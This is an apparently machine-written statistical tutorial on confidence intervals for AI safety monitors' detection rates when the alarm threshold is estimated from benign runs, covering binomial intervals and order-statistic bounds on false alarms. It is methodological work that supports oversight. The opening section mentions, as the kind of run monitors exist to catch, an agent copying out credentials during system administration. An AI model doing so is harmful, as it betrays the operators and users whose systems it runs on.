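# Confidence intervals for a monitor's detection rate when the alarm threshold is estimated

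## Monitors, thresholds and three claims about detection

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and opening web pages. A monitor is a second program, often another language model, that reads the record of such a run and returns a number called the monitor score. A higher score means a more suspicious run. Developers use monitors to find the rare run in which an agent does something harmful, such as copying out credentials during ordinary system administration. Runs that contain the behaviour the monitor should catch are called attack runs, and all others are benign runs.

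Researchers usually describe a monitor's performance with a phrase like "detects 80% of attacks at 1% false positives". Both percentages come from finite samples, so both carry sampling error. The phrase also has at least three meanings, and how each error matters depends on which one is intended.

### From a score to an alarm

A monitor scores each run and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations. The best monitor for spotting high-stakes inputs ranked a random positive case above a random negative one about 96% of the time, but it caught only 64% of the positives when its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm budget. A monitor can therefore rank cases well on average and still detect poorly at the low false-positive rates where alarms have to operate.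 For this reason, a forum post on reporting standards, *PSA*, calls for anyone presenting a classifier for misaligned behaviour to report its detection rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

The limit on false alarms is strict because people have to answer the alarms. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, study a set-up in which an alarm sends the agent's run to a human supervisor, whose time is limited. They therefore fix a tolerable rate of false alarms first, find the threshold that meets it on benign runs, and then count how many attacks score higher. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, converts false-positive rates into false alarms per day. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes about 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces roughly three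 false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces roughly 29.

Benign runs are used to set the threshold because the false-alarm rate depends only on benign runs. These runs form the calibration sample, of size n. The attack runs used to measure detection form the attack sample, of size m.

The false-positive rate (FPR) of a threshold is the probability that a new benign run raises an alarm. The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the probability that a new attack run, from the same population as the tested ones, raises an alarm. Medical statisticians call the detection rate sensitivity, and they call one minus the FPR specificity. Because both rates describe new runs, the fraction of alarms in a sample only estimates them.

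The target FPR, written α, is the false-alarm rate the developer aims for. The realised FPR is the true false-alarm rate of the threshold the developer sets, and it differs from the target by chance. A locked threshold is one the developer fixes before scoring the test data and does not change afterwards. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign chat prompts and kept it fixed for all the main comparisons on harmful requests.

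### How few scores set a strict threshold

If the target false-alarm rate is 1%, the threshold has to sit near the top of the sorted benign scores, with about one score in a hundred above it. Its value therefore depends almost entirely on the few benign runs that happened to look most suspicious. Changing the lowest 90% of the scores would not move the threshold, as long as they remained the lowest 90%.

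Of Karne's 10,000 prompts, 100 score above the threshold, which is comfortably enough to estimate it. Ben-Levi and colleagues calibrated on 620 benign runs with a target false-positive rate of 5%, so about 31 runs scored above their threshold. A 1% target would have left about six.

Thresholds are less reliable when they are estimated from smaller samples. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested monitors on instructions to robots, with a target false-positive rate of 1% and only 40 to 47 benign examples for each threshold. One percent of 47 is less than one example, so each threshold sat just above the highest benign score and depended on that one example. One threshold was so low that the monitor flagged 6 of 10 benign instructions from a task left out of the calibration data. Some of those false alarms presumably occurred because the new task was different, not because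 of sampling error, but the paper treats the thresholds as noisy and the resulting rates as indicative only.

The sample FPR from n benign runs can only be a multiple of 1/n. As the threshold falls, the sample FPR rises by 1/n each time the threshold passes a benign score and stays flat in between. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* therefore reports detection at the highest sample FPR within the budget, without interpolating between steps.

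Many language-model monitors give whole-number scores, so several benign runs can share the score used as the threshold. Gao's rule raises an alarm only when a score strictly exceeds the threshold, so ties can make the alarm harder to trigger than planned, but never easier.

### The ROC curve, intervals and coverage

Write F(t) for the FPR of a threshold t and D(t) for its detection rate. Lowering t raises both, or at least lowers neither. The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic, a name from early signal detection) plots D against F over all thresholds. Its height at α is ROC(α), the detection rate of the threshold whose true FPR is exactly α. Call that threshold t(α). Then

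ROC(α) = D(t(α)), where F(t(α)) = α.

*An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024) describes ROC(α) as one function inside another. The inner function uses the benign distribution to find the cut-off for a given α, and the outer function uses the attack distribution to find the detection rate at that cut-off. In practice both distributions are unknown, so an estimate of ROC(α) replaces each with a sample, and each sample adds its own error.

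A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data by a fixed procedure, that is meant to contain an unknown true value. Its coverage is how often the range would contain that value over repeated studies. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but some don't because the procedure leaves out a source of error or relies on an approximation that fails in small samples.

When a study has two samples, "repeated studies" can mean drawing new attack runs and keeping the same threshold, or drawing new benign runs as well and setting the threshold again. The choice of which true value the interval should contain matters even more, because the same interval can have full coverage for one quantity and poor coverage for another.

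### A running example

In this invented example, a developer has n = 500 benign runs and m = 40 attack runs, and wants an FPR of 1%. The benign scores are all different, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score strictly exceeds a chosen benign score. The table gives four possible choices.

| Threshold | Benign runs above it (of 500) | Attack runs above it (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest benign score | 0 (0%) | 25 (62.5%) |
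| Second-largest | 1 (0.2%) | 28 (70%) |
| Fifth-largest | 4 (0.8%) | 32 (80%) |
| Twelfth-largest | 11 (2.2%) | 35 (87.5%) |

One percent of 500 benign runs is five, so the usual practice is to set the threshold at the fifth-largest benign score and report 32/40 = 80% detection at 1% FPR. Only four benign runs exceed that score, and a threshold with exactly five above it would be the sixth-largest. The fifth-largest is still a sensible choice because its true FPR averages 5/501, almost exactly 1%, over many calibration samples.

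The measured detection rate already looks fragile in two ways. Each attack run accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and moving the threshold from the second-largest benign score to the fifth-largest, a difference of only three benign runs, changes the rate by ten points.

### Claim A: the detection rate of this alarm

On the first reading, the 80% is the detection rate at the threshold the developer locked, whatever that threshold's realised FPR. This rate is D(t), where t is the fifth-largest score in this calibration sample.

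Only the attack sample contributes error to this claim. Once the developer has locked the threshold, it is fixed, and each attack run exceeds it with the same probability D(t). If the runs are independent, the number out of 40 that exceed it follows a binomial distribution, and an ordinary binomial interval applies. A different calibration sample would have produced a different threshold with a different detection rate, but the interval would then be for that rate. Because the method is valid for every threshold the developer might have locked, it is also valid on average over all of them, and threshold error needs no correction.

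This argument requires that the attack runs were not used to choose the threshold. Medical studies often break that condition. In *Semiparametric Joint Inference for Sensitivity and Specificity at the Youden-Optimal Cut-Off*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) study the cut-off that maximises the detection rate minus the FPR. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are dependent because the analyst uses both the diseased and the healthy patients to find this cut-off. A developer who tries several thresholds on the attack sample and keeps the one that gives the best results has a similar problem.

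Claim A also doesn't cover false alarms. A monitor that raises an alarm on every run has a detection rate of 100%, and claim A would be correct for that monitor, with a tight interval. In the running example, a threshold at the fifth-largest score might have a true FPR of 2%. Reviewers would then get twice as many false alarms as they had planned for, but claim A would still be true and its interval valid. The interval therefore supports the statement "80% detection at our locked threshold", but it doesn't support adding "at 1% FPR".

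### Claim B: the detection rate at exactly α

On the second reading, the 80% figure estimates ROC(1%), the detection rate at the threshold whose true FPR is 1%. This rate depends only on the monitor and the two populations, not on which 500 benign runs the developer collected.

Both errors affect this estimate. The developer wants D at t(α) but measured it at the fifth-largest benign score, which may lie above or below t(α). If the calibration sample contained too few suspicious-looking benign runs, the threshold is too low and the detection count too high. No number of additional attack runs would fix this, because they would only make the estimate of the detection rate at the wrong threshold more precise.

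A binomial interval computed from 32/40 and presented as an interval for ROC(1%) is called the plug-in interval. It treats the estimated threshold as if it were the true one for the target FPR. Dowd and colleagues warn against it because it assumes the benign distribution is known in advance. The same calculation gives a sound interval for claim A.

Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) give an example of the difference in *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, using 141 patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and a clinical score that predicts a poor outcome. At a fixed cut-off of 4.5, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 26% to 54%, and the interval for specificity from 89.0% to 98.9%. When they instead fix specificity at 90% (an FPR of 10%), the interval for sensitivity runs from 32.8% to 68.8%. This second sensitivity interval uses the same patients and score, but it is higher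 and wider because it concerns a different point on the curve and has to allow for uncertainty about which cut-off gives 90% specificity. Robin and colleagues say the two kinds of interval "answer different questions", and that it would be wrong to report the sensitivity interval at a cut-off without the specificity interval.

Claim B is the natural one for comparing monitors because it holds them at the same true FPR. At their own locked thresholds, two monitors may have different realised FPRs, which gives the one with the laxer threshold an advantage in detection rate. For a deployed alarm, though, claim B is a little odd, because it describes a threshold nobody can set. Macskassy and Provost, in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*, note this objection to intervals that fix the FPR, since a user controls the threshold and has no independent control over the FPR. The distinction matters little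 with a very large calibration sample, because the locked threshold then lies close to t(α), but it still matters with 500 benign runs and a 1% target.

### Claim C: few false alarms and enough detections

The third reading is a joint claim that the locked threshold has an FPR of at most α and a detection rate of at least some floor β, so it is false if either bound fails. Most people probably understand a safety claim this way.

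Calibration error threatens the first part of the claim because the realised FPR may exceed α. Attack-sample error threatens the second part, since 40 runs may have made detection look better than it is. The usual threshold often fails to keep the realised FPR below α. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports simulations in which only about half the thresholds that met a 5% target on the sample had a true FPR below 5%.

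When the threshold is fixed, a confidence interval for the FPR is easy to combine with one for the detection rate. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) points out that the two estimates are then independent, since the first comes from benign cases and the second from positive ones. Macskassy and Provost describe the rectangle formed by the two intervals, which has confidence (1 − δ)² if each interval has confidence 1 − δ. Two 95% intervals give a joint confidence of 90.25%, and a developer who wants 95% for the pair needs about 97.5% for each. Tong and colleagues' NP-ROC bands carry a related guarantee. For each upper limit on the FPR, the band gives lower and upper bounds on the detection rate, with overall confidence of at least 1 − 2δ.

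Gao's standard for a valid alarm is a version of claim C. The threshold must give 95% confidence that the true FPR is within budget, which requires at least 59 independent benign cases when the budget is 5%. On the test data, the observed FPR must also be within budget and the observed detection rate must be at least 80%. None of Gao's four test settings met the full standard. The detection requirement is still weaker than claim C, because it compares the observed rate with the 80% floor without allowing for sampling error when the attack sample is small. A monitor with a true detection rate slightly under 80% could pass by luck, and Gao says that the 80% rule is not a hypothesis test.

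In the running example, a developer who wants to assert claim C has to use a higher benign score as the threshold, so that the false-alarm half of the claim is safer to assert. With the second-largest benign score as the threshold, the monitor detects 28 of 40 attacks, or 70%. The floor β must then be below 70%, by a margin that depends on how precisely 40 attack runs can estimate the detection rate.

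## Exact theory: the error from a small number of attacks

At a locked threshold with a true detection rate of D, the number of detections X among m independent attack runs is binomial:

P(X = x) = C(m, x) · D^x · (1 − D)^(m − x),

where C(m, x) is the number of ways to choose x runs out of m. With D = 80% and m = 40, the developer in the running example should expect 32 detections, give or take about 2.5. In roughly one study in six, the measured rate would be ten or more percentage points away from the true one.

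To build an interval, a statistician tests each candidate rate and keeps those under which the observed count would not be surprising. This is called inverting a test. The Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and Wald intervals are all built this way and differ only in the test.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, wanted limits that would be correct in a specified percentage of repeated samples, and they published charts for reading them off. Their test uses the binomial distribution itself. For a confidence level of 1 − δ, the lower limit L and the upper limit U solve

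P(X ≥ x, if D = L) = δ/2 and P(X ≤ x, if D = U) = δ/2.

With 32 detections out of 40 attacks and δ = 5%, L is 64.4%, the true rate at which 32 or more detections would occur 2.5% of the time. U is 90.9%, the true rate at which 32 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. L is 0% when there are no detections, and U is 100% when there are no misses.

Software finds the limits from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Imagine drawing m numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting each one below D as a detection. There are at least x detections exactly when the x-th smallest number is below D, and the x-th smallest of m uniform numbers has a Beta(x, m − x + 1) distribution. So

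L = the δ/2 quantile of Beta(x, m − x + 1),
U = the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(x + 1, m − x).

For 32/40 these are the 2.5% point of Beta(32, 9) and the 97.5% point of Beta(33, 8).

Whatever the true D is, the interval misses it less than 5% of the time. The lower limit lies above D only when the count is so high that, if D is the true rate, a count at least that high has a probability below 2.5%. All such counts form one upper tail, so their total probability is also below 2.5%. By the same argument for the lower tail, the upper limit lies below D with a probability below 2.5%.

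It usually misses D much less often than that, because the counts are whole numbers. Suppose D is exactly 80%. The interval excludes 80% when the count is 26 or lower (probability 1.9%) or 38 or higher (probability 0.8%), so the total error is 2.7% and the coverage is 97.3%. Excluding 80% at a count of 27 as well would raise the lower tail to 4.3%, above its limit of 2.5%. No rule based on the count alone can have exactly 95% coverage at every D, since 40 runs allow only 41 different counts and so only 41 different intervals. A method whose coverage never falls below 95% must therefore exceed 95% at nearly every D. Statisticians call such a method conservative. They also call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact", which refers to the binomial calculation and not to the coverage.

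### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval replaces the binomial tails with a normal approximation. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, the standard comparison of these methods, trace it to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. Write D̂ = x/m for the measured rate. If the true rate were D₀, the standard deviation of D̂ would be √(D₀(1 − D₀)/m). The score test accepts D₀ when D̂ lies within z of these standard deviations, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

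(D̂ − D₀)² ≤ z² · D₀(1 − D₀)/m.

This is a quadratic inequality in D₀, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

(x + z²/2)/(m + z²) ± [z√m/(m + z²)] · √(D̂(1 − D̂) + z²/(4m)).

For 32/40 the centre is 33.92/43.84 = 77.4%, which lies between the measured 80% and 50%. The half-width is 12.1 points, so the interval runs from 65.2% to 89.5%. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, point out that at 95% confidence the centre is almost the same as the rate after adding two successes and two failures to the data, here 34/44.

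The Wilson interval does not guarantee that each tail stays below 2.5%, so its coverage varies around 95% as D changes. At D = 80% with 40 runs, coverage is 92.8% because the interval from 27 detections ends at 79.9% and the one from 37 detections starts at 80.1%, so both narrowly miss D. If D were 79.9%, the interval from 27 detections would contain it and coverage would be 95.2%. Averaged over many possible values of D, coverage is close to 95%.

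The 95% Wilson interval can cover the true detection rate much less than 95% of the time when that rate is near 0% or 100%. With 39 detections out of 40, the interval ends at 99.56%. If the true rate is slightly higher than that, only a perfect 40 out of 40 gives an interval that contains it, which happens about 84% of the time. Agresti and Coull show that as the sample grows, this drop in coverage moves closer to the edge but stays almost as deep, with a minimum coverage of 83.5% for 10 observations and 83.8% for 100. Away from the edges the shortfall is small. In large samples where at least five misses are expected, Brown and colleagues put the lowest coverage at about 93.6%.

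### Why the Wald interval fails

The Wald interval is the one in most introductory textbooks:

D̂ ± z · √(D̂(1 − D̂)/m).

The Wald interval computes the standard deviation at the measured rate, while Wilson's test computes it at the candidate rate. The Wald interval's problem is that its centre is in the wrong place, not that it is too short. It is symmetric around D̂, but the binomial distribution is skewed near 0 and 1. For 32/40, the Wald interval is 67.6% to 92.4%, which is slightly wider than the Wilson interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that the Wald interval is also longer on average, except near 0 and 1.

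The formula breaks down when the observed detection rate is at or near 0% or 100%. With 40 detections out of 40, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. If the true rate is 99%, this happens 67% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true rate. Coverage is therefore 33%, and it falls towards zero as the true rate approaches 100%. With 37 to 39 detections, the upper limit is above 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show the same two faults on a real set of 20 tool-use questions for language models and argue against Wald intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred examples.

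Brown and colleagues show that the usual rule for trusting the Wald interval, that the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or at least 10, doesn't work. With 40 observations and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, yet coverage is only 91.9%. *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015), an MIT course handout, traces the shortfall to the Wald intervals from 14 and 26 successes, which narrowly miss 50%. The first ends at 49.8%, and the second starts just above 50%. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals from those counts do contain 50%, and both methods have 96.2% coverage at this sample size and rate.

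The table compares the three methods at 95% confidence. Agresti and Coull calculated the averages in the last column, giving every true rate from 0 to 100% equal weight.

| Interval | From 32/40 | From 40/40 | Coverage with 40 runs if D = 80% | Average coverage with 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 64.4% to 90.9% | 91.2% to 100% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Wilson | 65.2% to 89.5% | 91.2% to 100% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
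| Wald | 67.6% to 92.4% | 100% to 100% | 90.5% | 90.1% |

### Lower bounds and perfect scores

A safety claim usually needs only a lower bound on the detection rate. A one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound puts the whole 5% error in one tail, so it is slightly higher than the lower end of the two-sided interval. For 32 detections in 40 attacks, the one-sided bound is 66.8%. At the stricter threshold in the running example, where the monitor caught 28 of 40 attacks, it is 56.0%. A developer asserting claim C with that threshold would therefore have to set β at 56% or lower, even before allowing for error in the false-alarm rate.

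When the monitor catches every attack, the bound has a simple formula. The chance of 40 detections in 40 runs is D^40, and setting this equal to 5% gives

D = 0.05^(1/40) = 92.8%.

If a monitor detects all 40 of 40 attacks, we can claim with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 92.8%. At the same confidence, it takes 59 attacks without a miss to claim at least 95% detection, and 299 to claim at least 99%.

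The Wilson method is less safe for this purpose. Its one-sided lower bound for 40/40 is 93.7%, but a monitor with a true rate of 93.7% would detect all 40 attacks about 7% of the time, more than the 5% allowed for a 95% bound. Brown and colleagues note that lopsidedness matters more for one-sided intervals, because an error in one tail can't offset an error in the other.

The developer also has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided interval before seeing the results. MIT's handout describes the temptation to plan a two-sided interval and then, after a perfect score, move the whole error allowance to the lower limit because the upper limit is 100% anyway. For 40/40, that would raise the lower limit from 91.2% to 92.8%. Switching can also void the method's guaranteed coverage, which was the reason for using it. In the handout's example, with 20 observations and 99% confidence, coverage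 falls slightly short, to as low as 98.7% at some true rates.

### A guaranteed bound or typical accuracy

Most statisticians who have compared these intervals prefer Wilson's for everyday use. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer, and a simplified version of Wilson's for larger samples. The Jeffreys interval takes its limits from a Beta(x + ½, m − x + ½) distribution and always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. Bowyer and colleagues also favour Wilson or a Bayesian interval for language-model evaluations.

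This preference depends on how one interprets a confidence level. Agresti and Coull argue that most users understand 95% as how often a method is right across many different problems, not how often it is right in the worst case. By that standard, Wilson's interval is clearly better than Clopper-Pearson's. With 50 observations, Wilson's coverage is between 93% and 97% for about 94% of possible true rates, while Clopper-Pearson's is in that range for 62%. Wilson's coverage is below 90% for only 0.3% of possible true rates.

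Wilson's average coverage over all possible rates is less relevant to a safety claim, though, because the claim concerns one monitor with one true rate. If the monitor is very good, that rate may be in the narrow region near 100% where Wilson's coverage dips. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage cannot fall below the stated level. It adds that the binomial model is often literally correct for counts of this kind, so an exact method makes more sense for them than for most data.

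The guarantee also has little effect on the lower limit, which is the limit that matters for safety. With 32 of 40 attacks detected, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 2.3 percentage points wider than Wilson's, but its lower limit is only 0.9 points lower. Someone who will rely on a minimum detection rate should probably use the Clopper-Pearson bound. Wilson's interval is better for describing results, such as error bars on a chart of many monitors, where no single bound matters much and systematically wide intervals would mislead.

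### Why the threshold's own error drops out of claim A

A short proof confirms that claim A needs no correction for threshold error. Let T be the threshold, which varies from one calibration sample to another, and let I(X) be the interval computed from the detection count. Given T = t, the count is binomial with rate D(t), because the calibration runs carry no information about the attack runs. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee then gives

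P(I(X) contains D(T), given T = t) ≥ 95% for every t.

Averaging over t keeps the probability at 95% or more, so the guarantee also holds over repeated studies with new calibration samples.

The Wilson interval does not guarantee its nominal coverage, but the same argument shows that its coverage at a locked threshold is its ordinary coverage at D(t). In the running example, that might be 92.8% or 95.2%, depending on D(t). Repeated calibration would average over many such values and smooth out the jumps, but this does not help a developer with only one threshold.

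The proof holds even if the threshold is poor, or if the developer chose it using a separate set of attack runs instead of benign runs. It doesn't extend to claim B, which concerns the detection rate at t(α), not at T.

### A worked case from breast screening

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, followed this design with a model that scores mammograms and dismisses the least suspicious cases without a radiologist's review. Here a cancer corresponds to an attack run, and sending a case for review corresponds to an alarm. They scored every case with a model that had not trained on it. They then chose thresholds on 20% of the cases, aiming to keep at least 98% or 95% of cancers for review. They applied each threshold once to the other 80% and computed Clopper-Pearson bounds only on those cases. They counted each case once, however many images it had, because images of the same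 patient are not independent.

The Canadian dataset shows why the separate test was necessary. Of its 149 cancers, 119 were in the 80% of the data used for testing, which left 30 for choosing thresholds. With 30 cancers, a 98% target allows no misses and a 95% target allows one. The baseline model met both targets on those 30 cancers but fell short of both on the test cases.

The best model, at the threshold for the 98% target, dismissed 19.74% of the 4,797 test cases, or about 947. The one-sided 99% upper bound on the cancer rate among dismissed cases was 0.70%, which corresponds to one cancer among them. Cancer is rare in screening, so this rate would be fairly low even for a poor model, and it doesn't bound the share of cancers the model misses. A bound on detection must be computed from the 119 cancers. The model kept 118 of them for review, so the same formula gives a detection rate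 of at least about 94.6%, at 99% confidence. The measured rate was above the 98% target, but the true rate could still be a few points below the target.

The reporting rule weakens the guarantee somewhat. Shafie and colleagues give a result only if the model also met its target on the test cases, and otherwise print "N/A". The 99% confidence applies to all the tests together, including the failures. It may be lower among the reported results alone, because good luck on the test cases helps a model meet its target. The scores also come from five models, each trained on a different part of the data, so the bound describes the five combined, not any one model a clinic might install.

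## Exact theory: the error in a threshold set on benign data

The realised FPR of a threshold set on benign runs varies with the calibration sample, and nobody observes it directly. But for any monitor with continuous scores, its probability distribution depends only on the size n of the calibration sample and the rank r, counted from the top, of the benign score used as the threshold.

### From ranks to a Beta distribution

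As before, F(t) is the probability that a new benign run scores above t. Each run i in the calibration sample has a monitor score Sᵢ, and we define Uᵢ = F(Sᵢ). Uᵢ is the FPR the alarm would have if its threshold were Sᵢ, so the runs with the highest scores have the smallest Uᵢ.

If scores are continuous, each Uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1. It is below 0.01 exactly when the run is among the most suspicious 1% of all benign runs, which happens 1% of the time, and the same holds for any other fraction. The conversion from score to Uᵢ is the probability integral transform, and it gives the same uniform distribution for every monitor with continuous scores.

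The r-th largest score has the r-th smallest value of U, and that value is the realised FPR. Call it Q. It is at most p exactly when at least r of the n uniform values are, so

P(Q ≤ p) = P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ r).

As in the derivation of the Clopper-Pearson limits, this is a Beta(r, n − r + 1) distribution.

The n uniform values divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. Since r of those gaps lie below Q, the average of Q is r/(n + 1). Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, uses this average to show that r/n, the obvious label for the r-th largest score, is slightly too high. The fraction of calibration runs strictly above the threshold, (r − 1)/n, is too low.

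The derivation assumes that the benign runs are independent and come from the same population as the runs the monitor will score later. It also assumes that the monitor was not trained on these benign runs, since training on a run can lower its score.

### Tied scores

When scores are whole numbers, the values Uᵢ are no longer uniform, but the Beta distribution still gives an upper bound, provided the monitor raises an alarm only when a score strictly exceeds the threshold.

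We can show this by attaching a random number to every run, during calibration and afterwards, and using it to order runs that have equal scores. No two runs then tie, so the derivation applies. A rule that raises an alarm on every new run ranked above the r-th calibration run therefore has an FPR with exactly the Beta(r, n − r + 1) distribution. The strict rule raises an alarm on only those of these runs whose scores exceed the threshold, not those whose scores equal it, so its FPR cannot be higher.

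An alarm on scores at or above the threshold has no such protection. Suppose 3% of benign runs get the highest possible score, 10 out of 10. In a sample of 500, about 15 runs would score 10, so the fifth-largest score would also be 10. The at-or-above rule would then have an FPR of 3% against a target of 1%. The strict rule would never raise an alarm, so it would meet the FPR limit but detect nothing.

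Gao made this correction late, when an audit before submission changed the rule recorded in one test's threshold file from "at or above" to "strictly above". No test score equalled its threshold, so every decision stayed the same. Scheffe and Tukey (1945) had already extended limits of this kind from continuous distributions to all distributions in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*.

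### The fifth-largest of 500 scores

In the running example, n = 500 and r = 5, so the realised FPR follows Beta(5, 496). Its central 95% range is 0.33% to 2.04%. Two developers who calibrate the same monitor the same way could easily get alarm rates that differ by a factor of three or four. The table gives these figures for all four thresholds.

| Threshold | Average FPR | Central 95% range | One-sided 95% upper bound | Chance that the FPR exceeds 1% |
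|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest benign score | 0.20% | 0.005% to 0.74% | 0.60% | 0.7% |
| Second-largest | 0.40% | 0.05% to 1.11% | 0.95% | 4.0% |
| Fifth-largest | 1.00% | 0.33% to 2.04% | 1.82% | 44% |
| Twelfth-largest | 2.40% | 1.25% to 3.90% | 3.62% | 99.5% |

The usual threshold meets the 1% FPR limit on average, but its true FPR exceeds the limit 44% of the time. The same calculation explains the simulations by Tong and colleagues, in which about half the thresholds exceeded a 5% target. Each simulated data set had about 500 benign cases. The usual rule sets the threshold at the 26th-largest score, so that 25 cases exceed it, and the Beta distribution then gives a 55% chance that the true FPR is above 5%.

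Tong and colleagues also tried five-fold cross-validation, which splits the benign cases into five parts and averages the five false-alarm rates, but it did no better. With a fixed scoring function and equal parts, that average equals the false-alarm rate in the whole sample, so cross-validation adds no information about the threshold.

### Ranks that certify a false-alarm limit

A developer who wants confidence 1 − δ that the FPR is at most α can look for a rank that breaks the limit with probability δ or less. From the formula above, the r-th largest score breaks it with probability

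P(Q > α) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ r − 1).

This probability rises with r, so the developer takes the largest r for which it is still at most δ. With 500 benign runs, a 1% limit and δ = 5%, the probability is 0.7% at r = 1, 4.0% at r = 2 and 12.3% at r = 3. The developer therefore has to use the second-largest score as the threshold. The FPR at that threshold averages 0.4%, less than half the 1% limit. In the running example, the alarm then catches 28 attacks instead of 32.

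Tong and colleagues developed this rule for Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimizes misses while keeping false alarms under a fixed limit. Their algorithm works with any method that produces a score. It sets aside part of the benign data, computes the probability above for every rank, and takes the most permissive rank that qualifies. A follow-up, *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), points out that the guarantee holds for any amount of training data. A badly trained monitor still gets a valid threshold, but it will probably detect little.

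The developer has to choose r using only n, α and δ, before looking at any detection counts, because each upper bound in the table holds only for a rank fixed in advance.

### The smallest useful calibration sample

The safest rank is r = 1, the largest benign score. It breaks the limit only if all n benign runs fall outside the most suspicious fraction α of the population, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. If even this exceeds δ, no other rank can qualify. The calibration sample must therefore satisfy

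n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, a 5% limit needs 59 benign runs, a 1% limit needs 299 and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995, or roughly 3/α. A monitor that catches every attack in a test likewise needs 59 attacks to support a claim of 95% detection and 299 to support 99%, because both calculations find the smallest sample in which an event with probability α has at most a 5% chance of never occurring.

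The robot-instruction monitors mentioned earlier had a 1% FPR target and at most 47 benign examples for each threshold. A threshold set at the highest of 47 benign scores has a 62% chance of an FPR above 1%. One of Gao's tests, on web-browsing agents, had 23 independent benign cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. Gao's rule sets no threshold in such a case, so the monitor could not raise any alarms, and reporting its zero false alarms as a success would have been misleading.

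The minimum of 299 runs for a 1% limit is a poor choice because it puts the threshold at the largest benign score, where the average FPR is only 0.33%. The developer needs 473 runs to certify the second-largest score, 913 for the fifth-largest and 1,568 for the tenth-largest. With 1,568 runs the average FPR is 0.64%, so less of the allowed 1% goes unused.

These sample sizes come from factory quality control. The encyclopedia entry *Wilks, S. S* credits the statistician Samuel Wilks with inventing tolerance limits after Walter Shewhart asked for a way to make guarantees about mass-produced parts. A tolerance limit is a value, computed from a sample, that most of a population falls below (or above) with a stated confidence. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* describes the original problem of how large a sample must be for its smallest and largest values to enclose a desired proportion of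 any continuous population. Enclosing 95% of the population takes 93 observations at 95% confidence. A monitor's threshold needs only 59 because low scores cause no false alarms, so only the upper limit matters.

Murphy (*Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, 1948) extended the method beyond the sample's extremes and published charts for samples of up to 500. The charts show solutions to the same Beta equation for different numbers of excluded "blocks", the gaps between neighbouring observations. A developer with 500 benign runs who set the threshold at the second-largest score could use the charts to find an upper bound of about 0.95% on the false-alarm rate.

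### How many runs fix the rate precisely

Certification only puts an upper limit on the FPR. Someone comparing monitors at "0.1% FPR" also wants the realised rate to be close to 0.1%, which takes far more data.

Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, calculate the uncertainty for a verifier that checks whether an image came from an approved image generator. Approved images correspond to benign runs. They set thresholds on 10,000 approved images, using the 50th-largest score for a 0.5% target and the 10th-largest for 0.1%. The central 95% range of the realised FPR is 0.371% to 0.647% for the first target and 0.048% to 0.171% for the second. Even with 10,000 calibration scores, the FPR at the 0.1% target could be about half the intended rate or about 70% above it. To certify an FPR of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, they would have to use the fifth-largest score, which gives an average FPR of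 0.05%.

These ranges assume that the verifier and the distribution of images stay the same. A threshold with 100 of 10,000 benign scores above it, like the one Karne used for a 1% target, has a range of 0.82% to 1.21%. The total is the same as in the 0.1% case, so the difference comes from the number of scores above the threshold.

Berlin's planning rule makes this easy to see. For a fixed threshold with an FPR of α, the normal approximation puts the estimate from n benign runs within about 2√(α(1 − α)/n) of the truth, 95% of the time. Setting this margin equal to hα, where h is the relative error the developer will accept, and ignoring the factor 1 − α, gives

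n ≈ 4/(h²α).

Berlin writes the relative error as r, which is unrelated to the rank r used here. Under the rule, keeping a 0.1% rate within a quarter of its value, between 0.075% and 0.125%, requires 64,000 benign runs. For a 1% rate, keeping it within a quarter of its value requires 6,400 runs, and within a tenth requires 40,000.

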